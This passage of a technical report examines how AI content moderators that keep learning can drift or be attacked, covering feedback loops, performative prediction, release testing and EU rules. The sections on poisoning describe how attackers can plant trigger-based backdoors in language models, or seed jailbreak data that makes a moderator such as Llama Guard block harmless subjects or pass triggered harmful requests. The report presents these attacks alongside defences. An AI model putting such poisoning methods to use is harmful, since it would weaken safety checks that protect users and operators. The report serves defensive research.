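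Paired harmless examples, such as DARWIN's disguised harmless prompts, address the cause of rising false positives, but they cover only the current threat. The team should therefore also run every version on the same large set of ordinary requests and compare the results with those of both the first release and the previous one. With 100,000 harmless requests, the first 0.1-point increase would raise the number of flags from 500 to 600.

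### Training on the moderator's own verdicts

A moderator that trains on its own verdicts can become more certain of its mistakes. Let s be the probability it gives to "unsafe" and y the training label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Cross-entropy training pushes the log-odds of "unsafe" in proportion to y − s.

| Request | s | Correct label | Push from the correct label | Push from the moderator's own verdict | Push from its own probability |
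|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | 0.10 | Unsafe | +0.90 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged request | 0.60 | Safe | −0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |

Training the moderator on its own verdicts makes both mistakes worse. If it trains on its own probability instead, the example produces no update. In the test by Piet and colleagues, self-labelling probably worked because training on correct verdicts for easy variants of recurring templates helped the moderator classify harder ones.

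The remedy is to use labels that don't depend on the moderator. These can come from human reviewers, customers' reports or how the team built the example. The moderator can still help choose which examples to use, as it does at Sangfor.

### Bias that passes from teacher to student

A separate teacher solves that problem only if its own errors don't become the standard. Suppose a teacher tends to classify one region's slang as threatening, and the student learns to do the same during distillation. The team then uses the student as the teacher for the next version, or uses the student's verdicts as the reference labels for the next test. A later model that classifies the slang correctly would then appear wrong.

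Shenfeld and colleagues saw a faster version of this loop within a single training run. When the current student served as its own teacher, small random changes grew until training became unstable. A frozen copy of the original model was stable but learned less. The best results came from a moving average:

teacher ← α · student + (1 − α) · teacher

The tested values of α ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. With α = 0.02, the original weights make up only about 13% of the teacher after 100 steps. Averaging smooths out random changes, but a consistent bias in the student still reaches the teacher.

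Shenfeld and colleagues' student models also picked up habits that made sense only with the teacher's extra information, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had received no text. The team suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. That fix wouldn't suit a moderator that gives its verdict in the first token, because it would remove the verdict from training.

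To catch inherited bias, a team needs a fixed reference set with human labels that newer models are not allowed to change. The set should change only when the content policy does, and the team should then rescore the old versions too. The team also needs to compare each version with an early one. Sangfor measures its 5-point limit on losses against the version then in service, so five rounds could lose 25 points without breaking the rule. The actual losses were small. F1 on classical Chinese went from 96.7% to 96.1%, 95.6% and 95.2% over three rounds. In the role-play round, it was down to 93.8% before the repair step, which raised it to 96.4%.

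### Users and attackers who adapt

People also respond to the moderator. When it learns to block one disguise, attackers try another, which changes the traffic for the next update. Users with harmless requests may reword them or give up.

Users who give up after being wrongly blocked can skew the training data. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless questions about gambling and 100 harmful ones each day. The moderator wrongly blocks 30% of the harmless ones, and every month half of the people it wrongly blocks stop asking. After six months, about 377 harmless questions a day remain, and the harmful share has risen from 9% to 21% even though the number of harmful requests hasn't changed. A moderator that trains on this traffic will become more likely to block gambling questions. Users who reword their requests could cause a different problem if they learn the euphemisms attackers use. These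 effects are plausible, but the research on deployed moderators doesn't measure them.

A random sample of blocked items shows which harmless requests the moderator is blocking, but it can't include requests that people no longer send because of earlier blocks. Paired harmless examples can restore some of these requests to the training data if the team knows which ones are missing.

### Why a stable moderator need not be a good one

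This problem is formally called performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data it later has to predict. For example, a forecast of the fastest driving route can become wrong because many drivers follow it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as one case of it.

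Let D(θ) be the traffic that results from deploying a moderator with weights θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss on a labelled request z. The performative risk is the average loss on the traffic the moderator itself brings about:

PR(θ) = mean over z from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

The best moderator is the one with the lowest PR(θ). Ordinary retraining does something else. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains, it repeatedly fits the model to the data from the last deployment:

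θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of the mean over z from D(θ(t)) of ℓ(z; θ)

If this process stops changing the model, the model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the traffic that this one produces. Another model might still do better on the traffic it would produce than this one does on its own.

A hypothetical moderator can either block every gambling question or pass every one, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. If it passes them, people send 900 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones a day. If it blocks them, nearly all the users with harmless questions leave, and the daily total falls to 50 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones.

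| Deployed moderator | Daily traffic | Mistakes if it blocks | Mistakes if it passes | Average loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks all | 50 harmless, 100 harmful | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Passes all | 900 harmless, 100 harmful | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Both moderators are stable, because each makes fewer mistakes than the other on its own traffic. But the one that blocks everything has more than three times the average loss, and retraining will never replace it. (If a missed attack counted more than about 3.3 times as much as a wrong block, the blocking moderator would be the better one.)

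*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) notes that stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining converges on the worst model available. This can happen even in a model with a single weight θ between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and deploying θ makes the average z equal to 0.75θ. Retraining then sets the new weight to 0.75 times the old one, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to 0. Each new weight is the best fit to the latest data, but the performative risk (the average loss after deployment) is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and eventually to 0, its highest possible value.

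Proofs that retraining reaches a stable point usually assume a loss with a single minimum. Neural networks don't have such a loss, so a real moderation model may never reach a stable point.

The operator has to deploy a different moderator to find out whether it would do better. It could give a random 5% of users a more permissive version for a few weeks, long enough for some users who had stopped asking to come back. People would label samples of blocked and passed requests from these users and from everyone else. This test would suit a category such as gambling, but not one where a single missed attack could cause serious harm.

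## Poisoning of the training data by attackers

When a moderator learns from traffic, the people it screens write some of its training data, and a few of them may want to poison that data by adding examples meant to make the trained model worse. A jailbreak gets one request past the moderator, while successful poisoning changes its verdicts on many later requests, including other people's.

There appears to be no public account of anyone poisoning the training data of a deployed moderation model for AI assistants. The known real-world cases involve spam filters, and the evidence on language models and moderation models comes from lab experiments.

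### What attackers may want

Some attackers want the moderation model to treat a harmful pattern as acceptable. For example, a group that sells betting tips would want betting guides to enter the training data labeled "safe".

Some attackers want the moderator to block harmless content. A company could try to make it flag every request that mentions a competitor. An attacker might cause so many false positives that the operator loosens the moderator or switches it off, which lets harmful requests through.

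Either result can also come slowly, over many updates. Suppose the training data holds 400 near-identical harmful requests labelled unsafe, and attackers add 40 similar ones labelled safe before each update. As in the earlier betting example, the moderator's probability of "unsafe" settles at the share of unsafe labels, so after k updates

p = 400 / (400 + 40k)

The probability is 91% after one update, 67% after five, 50% after ten and 48% after eleven. If the moderator blocks at 50% or more, it blocks these requests through the tenth update and passes all of them after the eleventh. Comparing each version's probabilities with those of the first version would reveal the fall much earlier than comparing only verdicts, which don't change until the eleventh update. A real model won't follow the formula this closely, but small changes can build up in the same way.

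### The record from spam filters

Spam filters had this problem first, because many of them retrain on mail that anyone can send. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in the laboratory (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). They added attack emails full of ordinary words, correctly labeled as spam, to a training set of real emails. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

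SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score,

score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. In an invented case, "invoice" appears in 10 of 5,000 spam emails and 100 of 5,000 legitimate ones, so its score is 0.09. After 101 attack emails that contain the word, the score is 0.52. Every label is right, and the filter still learns something false.

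The attack was conspicuous because the attack emails, when they made up 2% of the messages, contained more than six times as much text as all the other mail. A modern moderation model also processes words in context, so it wouldn't fail in exactly the same way.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. When they used 300 attack emails and correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target, they changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

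They then tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email, and rejects the email if it causes too many extra mistakes. This caught every email from the broad attack and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. It couldn't detect emails from the targeted attack, because the damage appears only on a future email that isn't in the test. The defence would also be slow for a moderation model. One training run takes Sangfor about six hours, so testing 4,000 examples one at a time would take 24,000 hours. A team could test whole clusters of examples instead.

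Attackers have also tried this on live systems. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". The article doesn't report how much effect this had. Feedback has also been used against legitimate content. In 2017, a group from the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app-store rankings.

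### Experiments on language models

Even a small percentage of poisoned data can compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents designed to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

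Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning when they trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests could miss the attack. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened the trigger's effect.

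These attackers could write both the request and the model's answer, so they had more control than someone who can only send requests to a moderator. They also attacked general language models.

### Experiments on a moderator

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for moderators. It tests an attack on Rapid Response, the forerunner of SESG that generates training data from a few observed jailbreaks. The attackers could only submit jailbreaks, and had no access to the labels or the harmless examples. They altered 18 of the 900 seed jailbreaks, and those 18 produced about 1% of the 6,000 training examples. The moderator was Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4.

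| Attacker's aim | Requests tested | Wrong verdicts after poisoning (%) | Wrong verdicts without poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a format | Harmless multiple-choice questions | 100 | About 0 |
| Block a subject | Harmless questions on professional law | 98 | About 0 |
| Pass requests with a trigger | Harmful requests with Harry Potter references | 87 | 6 |
| Pass requests with a trigger | Jailbreaks rewritten around Harry Potter | 55 | 0 |

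The damage was often limited to the subjects the attack targeted. Across five targeted subjects, the moderator wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% of harmless questions on other subjects. Huang and colleagues stopped training only once the moderator was at least 90% accurate on validation examples of each kind of jailbreak, so a team that checked only that accuracy would have released the moderator.

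Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. In the first, a language model screened the seeds. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones, or about two in 18, and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second defence was to write the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This lowered the false positive rate on professional law from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance, and they expect that attackers who adapt to the defence will do better.

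They conclude that such a system can't be fast, general and hard to poison at once. The experiments show that generating many examples from a few seeds gives each seed more influence, but they don't prove that a system can't have all three properties.

### Poisoned memory and thresholds

Attackers can also poison a moderator through its memory, without any change to its weights. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which poisoned memories compromised AI agents across sessions. The paper's own system adds a security rule to memory only after a judge finds that the agent did something harmful, which keeps attackers from writing rules directly. In the experiments, however, the agent and the judge were the same model, so an attack that fools one may fool the other.

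Attackers can also target the decision threshold, which the operator may need to reset when an update changes the model's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested this on linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's two-stage system. The threshold was reset to flag 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts, or ten prompts. If ten of the stored prompts are actually harmful and have very high scores, they make up the whole 1%, and the threshold rises to their level. In the experiments, the probes then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

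An attacker needs inside access, or control of whoever supplies the stored prompts, to change them. Shire and Kim also tried setting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic, which any user can influence. When 1% of that traffic was poisoned, 15% to 49% of harmful prompts were still flagged, and when 2% was poisoned, less than 2% were. A small, well-guarded set of harmless prompts is therefore a better basis for a threshold than live traffic.

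### Thirty accounts and a batch of 4,000

If 30 similar messages are enough to bring a cluster to Sangfor's blue team, so are 30 accounts that send one message each.

If those 30 messages went directly into a batch of 4,000 training examples, they would make up 0.75% of it. But SESG uses them as seeds for the whole batch, so each message influences about 133 examples on average.

Attackers could also mix a few messages into a genuine cluster. Three bad seeds in 30 would affect about 400 of the 4,000 examples if every seed had equal influence. Their influence may be smaller in practice, because SESG derives general rules from the seeds and checks the results against the blue team's description.

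If the operator counts only one message per account, an attacker can no longer create a cluster with one account but still can with 30. Raising the minimum cluster size to 300 would require ten times as many accounts, but it would also slow the discovery of real threats. A real attack that appears five times a day would take 60 days to form a cluster instead of six.

Limits also encourage people to get more accounts. Bursztein describes busy black markets for accounts and internet addresses, and attributes their growth largely to rate limits. He recommends preventing any small group from supplying much of the training data, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. This makes an attack more expensive, but a well-funded attacker can still afford it.

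The operator could require reports from several customers instead of several accounts. An attacker would then need access through more than one customer. But Sangfor might wait too long to act on a threat that only one bank sees.

### Human confirmation and the cost of waiting

Ming and colleagues say they keep the human check because it keeps the evidence clean and makes the loop hard to poison. Their experiments don't test this claim, since they don't include a poisoning attack.

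The human check takes about two hours of a 16-hour round. If an attack gets through 100 times a day, removing the check would stop about eight of those requests. If reviewers work eight hours a day and clusters arrive at random times, clusters also wait an average of about 5.3 hours for review to start, and another 22 requests get through in that time. A poisoned batch could affect far more requests than that, so the check is probably worth the delay for most kinds of harm. Checking fifteen threats in two months would take about 30 hours of staff time.

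Reviewers should read every seed message. If three of 30 are bad and reviewers read only ten, picked at random, they have a 28% chance of missing all three. At a minute each, reading all 30 takes half an hour.

Attackers who can't get bad data past the reviewers can still waste the reviewers' time. Ten fake clusters a day, at ten minutes each, would take 100 hours to review over two months, more than three times as long as the 15 real threats. People also make mistakes, and some of those mistakes last because SESG saves the checking instructions it derives from the blue team's description and reuses them if the same threat returns.

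### Labels, records and rollback

False reports do less damage if the operator uses user reports only to decide what to review. Independent reviewers can then supply the labels, although they cost more and take longer. Bursztein also advises against linking user feedback directly to penalties.

ADRAG, Apple's retrieval-based moderator, adds an example to its knowledge base only if all the example's labellers agree on the label. This makes it hard to insert a false label, but if anyone can label examples, one attacker can keep a real attack out of the knowledge base by disagreeing. The rule works better with labellers the operator has vetted.

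Even correct labels can't prevent all poisoning, as the SpamBayes attack shows. Tests on examples kept out of training can catch some of the remaining damage if they cover the right subjects. Suppose 100 of 100,000 harmless test requests concern professional law, and a poisoned moderator flags 98 of them. The overall false positive rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%. The team would see the problem at once if it measured the rate for legal questions separately, but it has to think of that category first.

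Delaying an update gives the operator time to notice fake accounts. But if an attack sends 100 requests a day, a week's delay would let 700 more through. The operator could hold back only data from new or unknown accounts, and use a rule written by its own reviewers in the meantime.

If a poisoned version reaches users, going back to the previous version quickly fixes the weights but doesn't clean the training data. Sangfor retrains from the base model on everything it has kept, so the poison would return in the next round unless the team removed it. If attackers had supplied the seeds for the gambling round, all 2,740 examples kept from that round could be suspect.

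To find those examples, the team needs provenance records, which show where each example came from. A useful record includes the original message or report, the account behind it, the model that wrote the variant, the person who approved the seed and every version of the moderation model trained on the example. The team can then delete everything that came from a bad seed and retrain. However, these records keep sensitive conversations linked to accounts, which creates a privacy risk and may conflict with limits on how long the operator can store those conversations.

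### How exposed the two methods are

In online policy distillation, attackers can choose inputs but not labels, because the teacher supplies the labels. A false "not spam" report therefore has no direct effect. An attacker can still look for requests that the teacher mislabels and send many of them, and the student will learn the same mistake.

Attackers can also crowd out useful examples. In the earlier example, detection methods pick 8,000 requests a day for the teacher, including 80 missed attacks. If attackers send 8,000 unusual but harmless requests that the same methods also pick, there are 16,000 candidates for 8,000 places. A random choice among them would include only about 40 of the missed attacks. Limits per account help, as does reserving some of the teacher's time for random traffic.

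Self-adversarial evolution gives users less opportunity to poison the training data because the generator writes its own attacks. A closed system with a fixed set of starting requests uses no live traffic. But the moderator doesn't learn to catch the kinds of attack that the generator fails to cover, and an attacker can use those without poisoning anything. SESG's failure on a low-resource language is an example, although its generator doesn't train against the moderator.

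DARWIN fills some of its gaps with strategies from public sources, which lets outsiders influence its training. Its filters should remove many bad examples, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would stop deliberate poisoning.

A system that combined the two methods might use attacks from live traffic as seeds for the generator. Users could then influence many training examples with a few messages, as they could in the Rapid Response experiment. A human check would be most important between the live traffic and the generator, because a reviewer there would read 30 messages instead of 4,000.

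## Testing an update before release

Once a candidate version exists, the team has to release it, repair it or reject it. It should compare the candidate with the running version on four things: recall on the new threat, recall on each old one, false positives on current traffic, and speed. In the running example of 1,000,000 requests a day, the comparison might look like this:

| Measure | Running version | Candidate |
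|---|---|---|
| Recall on the new attack family (200 attacks a day) | 20% | 92% |
| Recall on one old family (100 attacks a day) | 90% | 84% |
| Recall on all other families (700 attacks a day) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate on current traffic | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Time within which 90% of checks finish | 60 ms | 61 ms |

The candidate stops 138 more attacks a day but wrongly blocks 999 more harmless requests, about seven for every extra attack it stops. That may be acceptable for malware but probably not for gambling tips. The team could first try to repair the candidate by replaying more examples of the weakened family and adding harmless look-alikes. It should reject a candidate that hasn't improved on the new threat or that keeps failing after repairs. Sangfor's release rule covers the new and old threats but sets no limit on false positives in ordinary traffic.

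Speed can also determine which model to release. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a moderator that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing AI agents. The target was for 90% of checks to finish within 100 ms. The chosen model let through 15% of generic adversarial requests and had a median time of 95 ms. Another model let through only 7%, but its median time was 150 ms and it blocked slightly more harmless requests. The team should measure speed at peak load, because checks can slow down as traffic increases. On Uber's finished system, the 99th-percentile time per check rose from 77 ms at 5 requests a second to 104 ms at 50.

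### Keeping each attack campaign on one side of the split

Uber's moderator is a general-purpose language model that follows written lists of what each agent may and may not do. Updating it usually means editing these lists, but the same testing procedure would also work for a change to the model's weights.

Pal and colleagues divide their examples into pools before work on the update begins. Developers look for improvements in one pool, and the candidate update passes or fails based on its results on separate held-out pools. All messages from one attack campaign stay in the same pool, along with near-duplicates and related conversations.

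Suppose a team has 300 attack messages from ten campaigns, with 30 near-identical messages in each. The deployed version catches 10% of the 300 messages. The candidate catches every message from the campaigns it was trained on, but only 40% of the messages from other campaigns.

| How the team splits the 300 messages | Recall before | Recall after | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, half for training | 10% | 100% | 90 points |
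| Five whole campaigns for training, five for testing | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The random split puts messages from every campaign in both the training and test sets, which triples the measured gain. The next campaign will be new to the moderator, so a gain of 30 points is the better forecast. It is still rough, because the 150 test messages amount to only five independent results if the candidate catches either all or none of each campaign's messages.

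### Labels that don't depend on the moderator

Uber tests each candidate on three held-out pools: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult boundary cases, and samples of live traffic. The candidate must meet set thresholds on all three, but Pal and colleagues don't publish the thresholds.

A stronger model labels each live sample without seeing the moderator's verdict, which might bias it towards agreement. Reviewers then check the cases where the two models disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree.

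Reviewing requests on which both models agree can reveal mistakes they share. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 10,000 requests, and the moderator is wrong on 60 of these. A team that reviewed only the disagreements would count 60 errors. If both models are also wrong on 0.5% of the other 9,900 requests, the moderator's actual total is about 110. Reviewing 1,000 of the agreements would turn up about five of the shared errors, enough to show that the first count was too low.

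Pal and colleagues also tested successive edits to the lists on a benchmark, scoring each version on examples that hadn't influenced it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. After the last edit, the share of forbidden requests let through fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, but the share of legitimate requests blocked rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The examples differed for each version, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

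Uber reports that in production the moderator blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and lets through less than 2% of those it should block. The paper doesn't give the number of examples behind these figures.

### How many harmless examples a test needs

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it tests the two versions on separate random samples, each sample needs

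n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.006. The answer is about 68,000 harmless requests per version.

The team can manage with fewer if it runs both versions on the same requests, because only the requests on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose both versions flag 0.4% of harmless requests, only the candidate flags another b = 0.2%, and only the running version flags another c = 0.1%. Then

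n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

This gives about 18,500 requests. The versions disagree on only about 56 of them, so reviewers can read those and skip the rest.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of comparison into an automatic release test. One possible condition is that the new model's predictions differ from the old model's on at most 10% of inputs. Software can check this without any labels, so it provides an early warning that takes little effort. A moderation model would need a much lower limit, because changing even 1% of its verdicts would affect 10,000 requests a day in the running example.

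### Why a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to decide whether to release an update. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team tries 20 of them on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. When a team reuses one set, developers also learn from each result what passes, and later candidates can fit the quirks of that set.

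Renggli and colleagues calculate how large the set must be to allow for this. For H versions, with developers told after each test whether it passed,

n = (ln(1/δ) + H ln 2) / (2ε²)

where ε is the allowed error in the measured accuracy and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε at one percentage point and δ at 0.01%, a single version needs about 46,000 labelled examples. Testing 32 versions takes 63,000 if the developers never see the results and 157,000 if they see each one. The H ln 2 term is there because 32 pass-or-fail results can form 2³² different sequences, each of which could lead the developers to a different model.

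This calculation gives a worst case because it treats the developer as an adversary trying to overfit the hidden test, as *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) points out. Real developers usually overfit less, so a smaller test set may last longer than the formula suggests.

Renggli and colleagues address this by limiting how many times a test set can be used. When the team reaches the limit, the test set becomes development data and the team collects a new one. Sangfor completes about seven updates a month, so a limit of 32 uses would last about four and a half months, or less if some candidates need a second test.

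### Regime-Conditional Verification

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) describe a system that decides whether to accept a repair, try again or retrain the moderator. They tested it only in the laboratory, on public datasets.

The system first estimates whether each verdict is correct, using two linear probes on the moderator's internal state. One probe is for "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing harm, and the other is for "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something harmless. Each probe gives a probability that the verdict matches the operator's content policy, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability is below 50%. Using separate probes gave better agreement with the policy than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

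Sandoval and Topcu tried this on three moderators and two datasets. The corrections caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the moderators had missed. With Llama-Guard-3 on one dataset, they caught 70%, compared with 22% for probes given only the moderator's confidence. This fits the earlier finding that moderators' confidence is often high on attacks they miss.

The language model GPT-5-Nano supplied the reference labels for training and for the main results. Agreement with those labels rose in all six combinations of moderator and dataset. When Sandoval and Topcu used human labels instead, accuracy fell in two of the six combinations. In one of these, WildGuard's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.7% on a dataset that overlaps with its training data. A moderator that already agrees closely with people may therefore get worse when its probes are trained on labels from a less accurate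 judge.

#### What raises an alarm

The probes also monitor the traffic. For each kind of verdict, the system counts how many verdicts have a probability of being correct below 50% and how many have one below 95%. It learns the normal rates from traffic without the new attacks, then adds up the evidence that a rate has increased.

For example, suppose 5% of verdicts normally fall below one of the limits, and the system is set to detect a rise to 10%. Each such verdict adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a running total. Every other verdict subtracts about 0.05, but the total can't fall below zero. At the normal rate, 100 verdicts lower the total by about 1.7 on average. At 10%, they raise it by about 2.1, so it eventually crosses the alarm threshold.

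In the main test, a new category of harm grew from 0% to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs with the new category, when it made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and in 14 of 90 runs without it. A standard check on the distribution of confidence scores also detected the category in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, but with no false alarms.

An attack that makes up 11.5% of traffic is very common. The new family in the running example makes up 0.02%, and the experiment provides no evidence that the alarm would detect it. The method looks better suited to detecting large changes in traffic than rare attacks.

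#### The audit and the acceptance rule

After an alarm, the system records the current mixture of old and new traffic and has 300 items labelled in those proportions. The mixture affects the measured recall. Suppose the moderator catches 90% of old attacks and 30% of new ones. If 10% of attacks are new, overall recall is 84%. An audit of only old attacks would give 90%, and one with equal numbers of old and new attacks would give 60%. The probes' probabilities also depend on the traffic used to fit them.

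The system refits the probes on the labelled items and tests them on another 300 from the same mixture. It accepts the candidate if

- recall is no more than 5 points below its value before the new attacks, and
- the share of harmless items blocked is no more than 5 points above its earlier value.

If the candidate fails, the system adds 300 more training labels and tries again, up to four attempts. If all four fail, it fine-tunes the moderator itself.

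Sandoval and Topcu ran this loop on 100 simulated attack campaigns, using Llama-Guard-3. The system accepted a repair in 79 of them, 64 on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the test, and the maximum was 1,500. When the system could use as many labels as the data could supply, it accepted 87 repairs.

Accepted updates don't always improve the moderator. Of the 79 accepted, 44 raised recall, 27 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The rule can accept an update that brings no improvement, as long as the moderator stays within 5 points of its old performance.

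The tolerance is also too loose for live traffic. In the running example, blocking another 5% of harmless requests would add about 50,000 wrong blocks a day. An update could stop detecting a whole attack family and still stay within a limit on overall recall. If a family makes up 5% of attacks and recall on it falls from 90% to zero, overall recall falls by only 4.5 points. A production rule should therefore require a separate test for each important family and set a much tighter limit on false positives.

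#### Escalation to fine-tuning

Sandoval and Topcu demonstrated the fine-tuning step once, on a disinformation campaign where repairs had failed even with 3,720 labels. They fine-tuned the moderator on 480 examples, which took about six minutes, and ran the training with five random seeds. On average, the moderator's own recall rose from 76.3% to 82.5%, but the share of harmless items blocked also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. On a large test set, four of the five versions blocked too many harmless items to pass. After the probes were refitted, all five passed.

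But the original moderator with refitted probes also passed the large test, with 78.4% recall. It had failed only the 300-item test, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

That small test contained only 47 harmful items, and the rule required recall of at least 76.05%. By binomial arithmetic, a candidate with the original recall of 81.05% would fail about 17% of the time, and one whose true recall had fallen to 70% would pass about 21% of the time. A team that relies on 300 labels should expect both mistakes, and could label a larger set before retraining or releasing a doubtful version.

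### Silent running, staged release and rollback

A candidate that passes these tests can classify live traffic alongside the old version without its decisions taking effect, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment. Uber uses this stage to find cases where the two versions disagree, so that people can examine them. The paired false-positive test is also easiest to run at this stage, because one day's traffic contains far more than 18,500 harmless requests.

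Silent running can't show how the assistant would answer requests that the old version blocks, or how users would react to the candidate's decisions.

The next stage is to use the candidate's decisions for a small share of users. In the running example, a faulty version that blocks 10% of harmless requests would wrongly block about 100,000 requests a day if released to everyone, but about 1,000 if released to 1% of users.

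The team should decide in advance what would make it stop the release. In a 1% release, the old version would flag about 58 requests a day. With a limit of 90 flags a day, chance alone would almost never bring the count to the limit, but a doubling of the false positive rate would push it over on about 95% of days. The limit wouldn't catch a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, which adds only ten flags a day, so the staged release can't replace the earlier test.

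At Uber, a person has to approve each version before it takes effect. The approved version is a fixed snapshot, so later edits to the lists can't change it during the release. If something goes wrong, the team stops the release and keeps or restores the old snapshot. For a moderator with updated weights, the snapshot should include the decision thresholds, the content policy and any memory entries along with the weights, since restoring the old weights with new thresholds could create an untested version.

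If the operator has added a temporary rule against the new attack, it should keep that rule available until the full release has proved stable, in case it has to roll back.

### The EU rule on systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops. The paragraph doesn't specify test sizes, tolerances or a release procedure.

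The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in certain fields of use, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The fields include biometrics, employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review also lists law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

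Screening messages to a general-purpose chatbot isn't one of these fields, so an ordinary moderator probably doesn't fall under Article 15(4). It could still be covered as part of a larger high-risk system, such as an assistant that assesses job applicants. A moderator that blocks self-harm instructions might also count as a "safety component", which the amended law defines partly as a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. But under the product-safety route, a safety component is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product that requires a third-party assessment, as some medical devices do.

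It is also unclear whether "continue to learn" includes a moderator like Sangfor's, whose weights stay fixed between releases. Frequent updates could also end an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline. These systems are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, and the regulation's explanation of the exemption doesn't settle whether retraining counts as such a change.

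Another part of the 2026 amendments may affect moderators sooner. From December 2026, the law bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The ban can cover a system not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation, safeguards can include prompt guardrails and content filters, and providers should fix reported ways around them. If a provider relies on a moderator to meet this duty, delaying a needed update could create a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

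## Measuring an adapting moderator over time

A release test compares two versions of a moderator on one day. Neither that test nor a single benchmark score can show how well a changing moderator has protected the service over several months.

Suppose attackers send 100 requests a week using a new attack, and two moderators miss all of them at first. One operator releases an update after one week and the other after eight, and both updated versions catch 97% of the requests. A benchmark run at the end of week ten gives both moderators the same score, but the first has let through 127 of these requests and the second 806.

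Older scores also predict a model's current accuracy less well. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 frozen language models on 12 datasets with dated examples, such as patents and news questions, and tried to predict each model's accuracy in the next period. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the prediction error by about a third. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth, and forecasting methods that also used the trend reduced the error further. None of the tasks was moderation, and nobody chose inputs to fool the models. Moderation traffic probably changes faster, so an operator should score the moderator every week or month and give recent results the most weight.

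### Testing on each period before training on it

In test-then-train evaluation, the moderator judges each period's traffic before it trains on any of it:

score(t) = recall of θ(t−1) on D(t)

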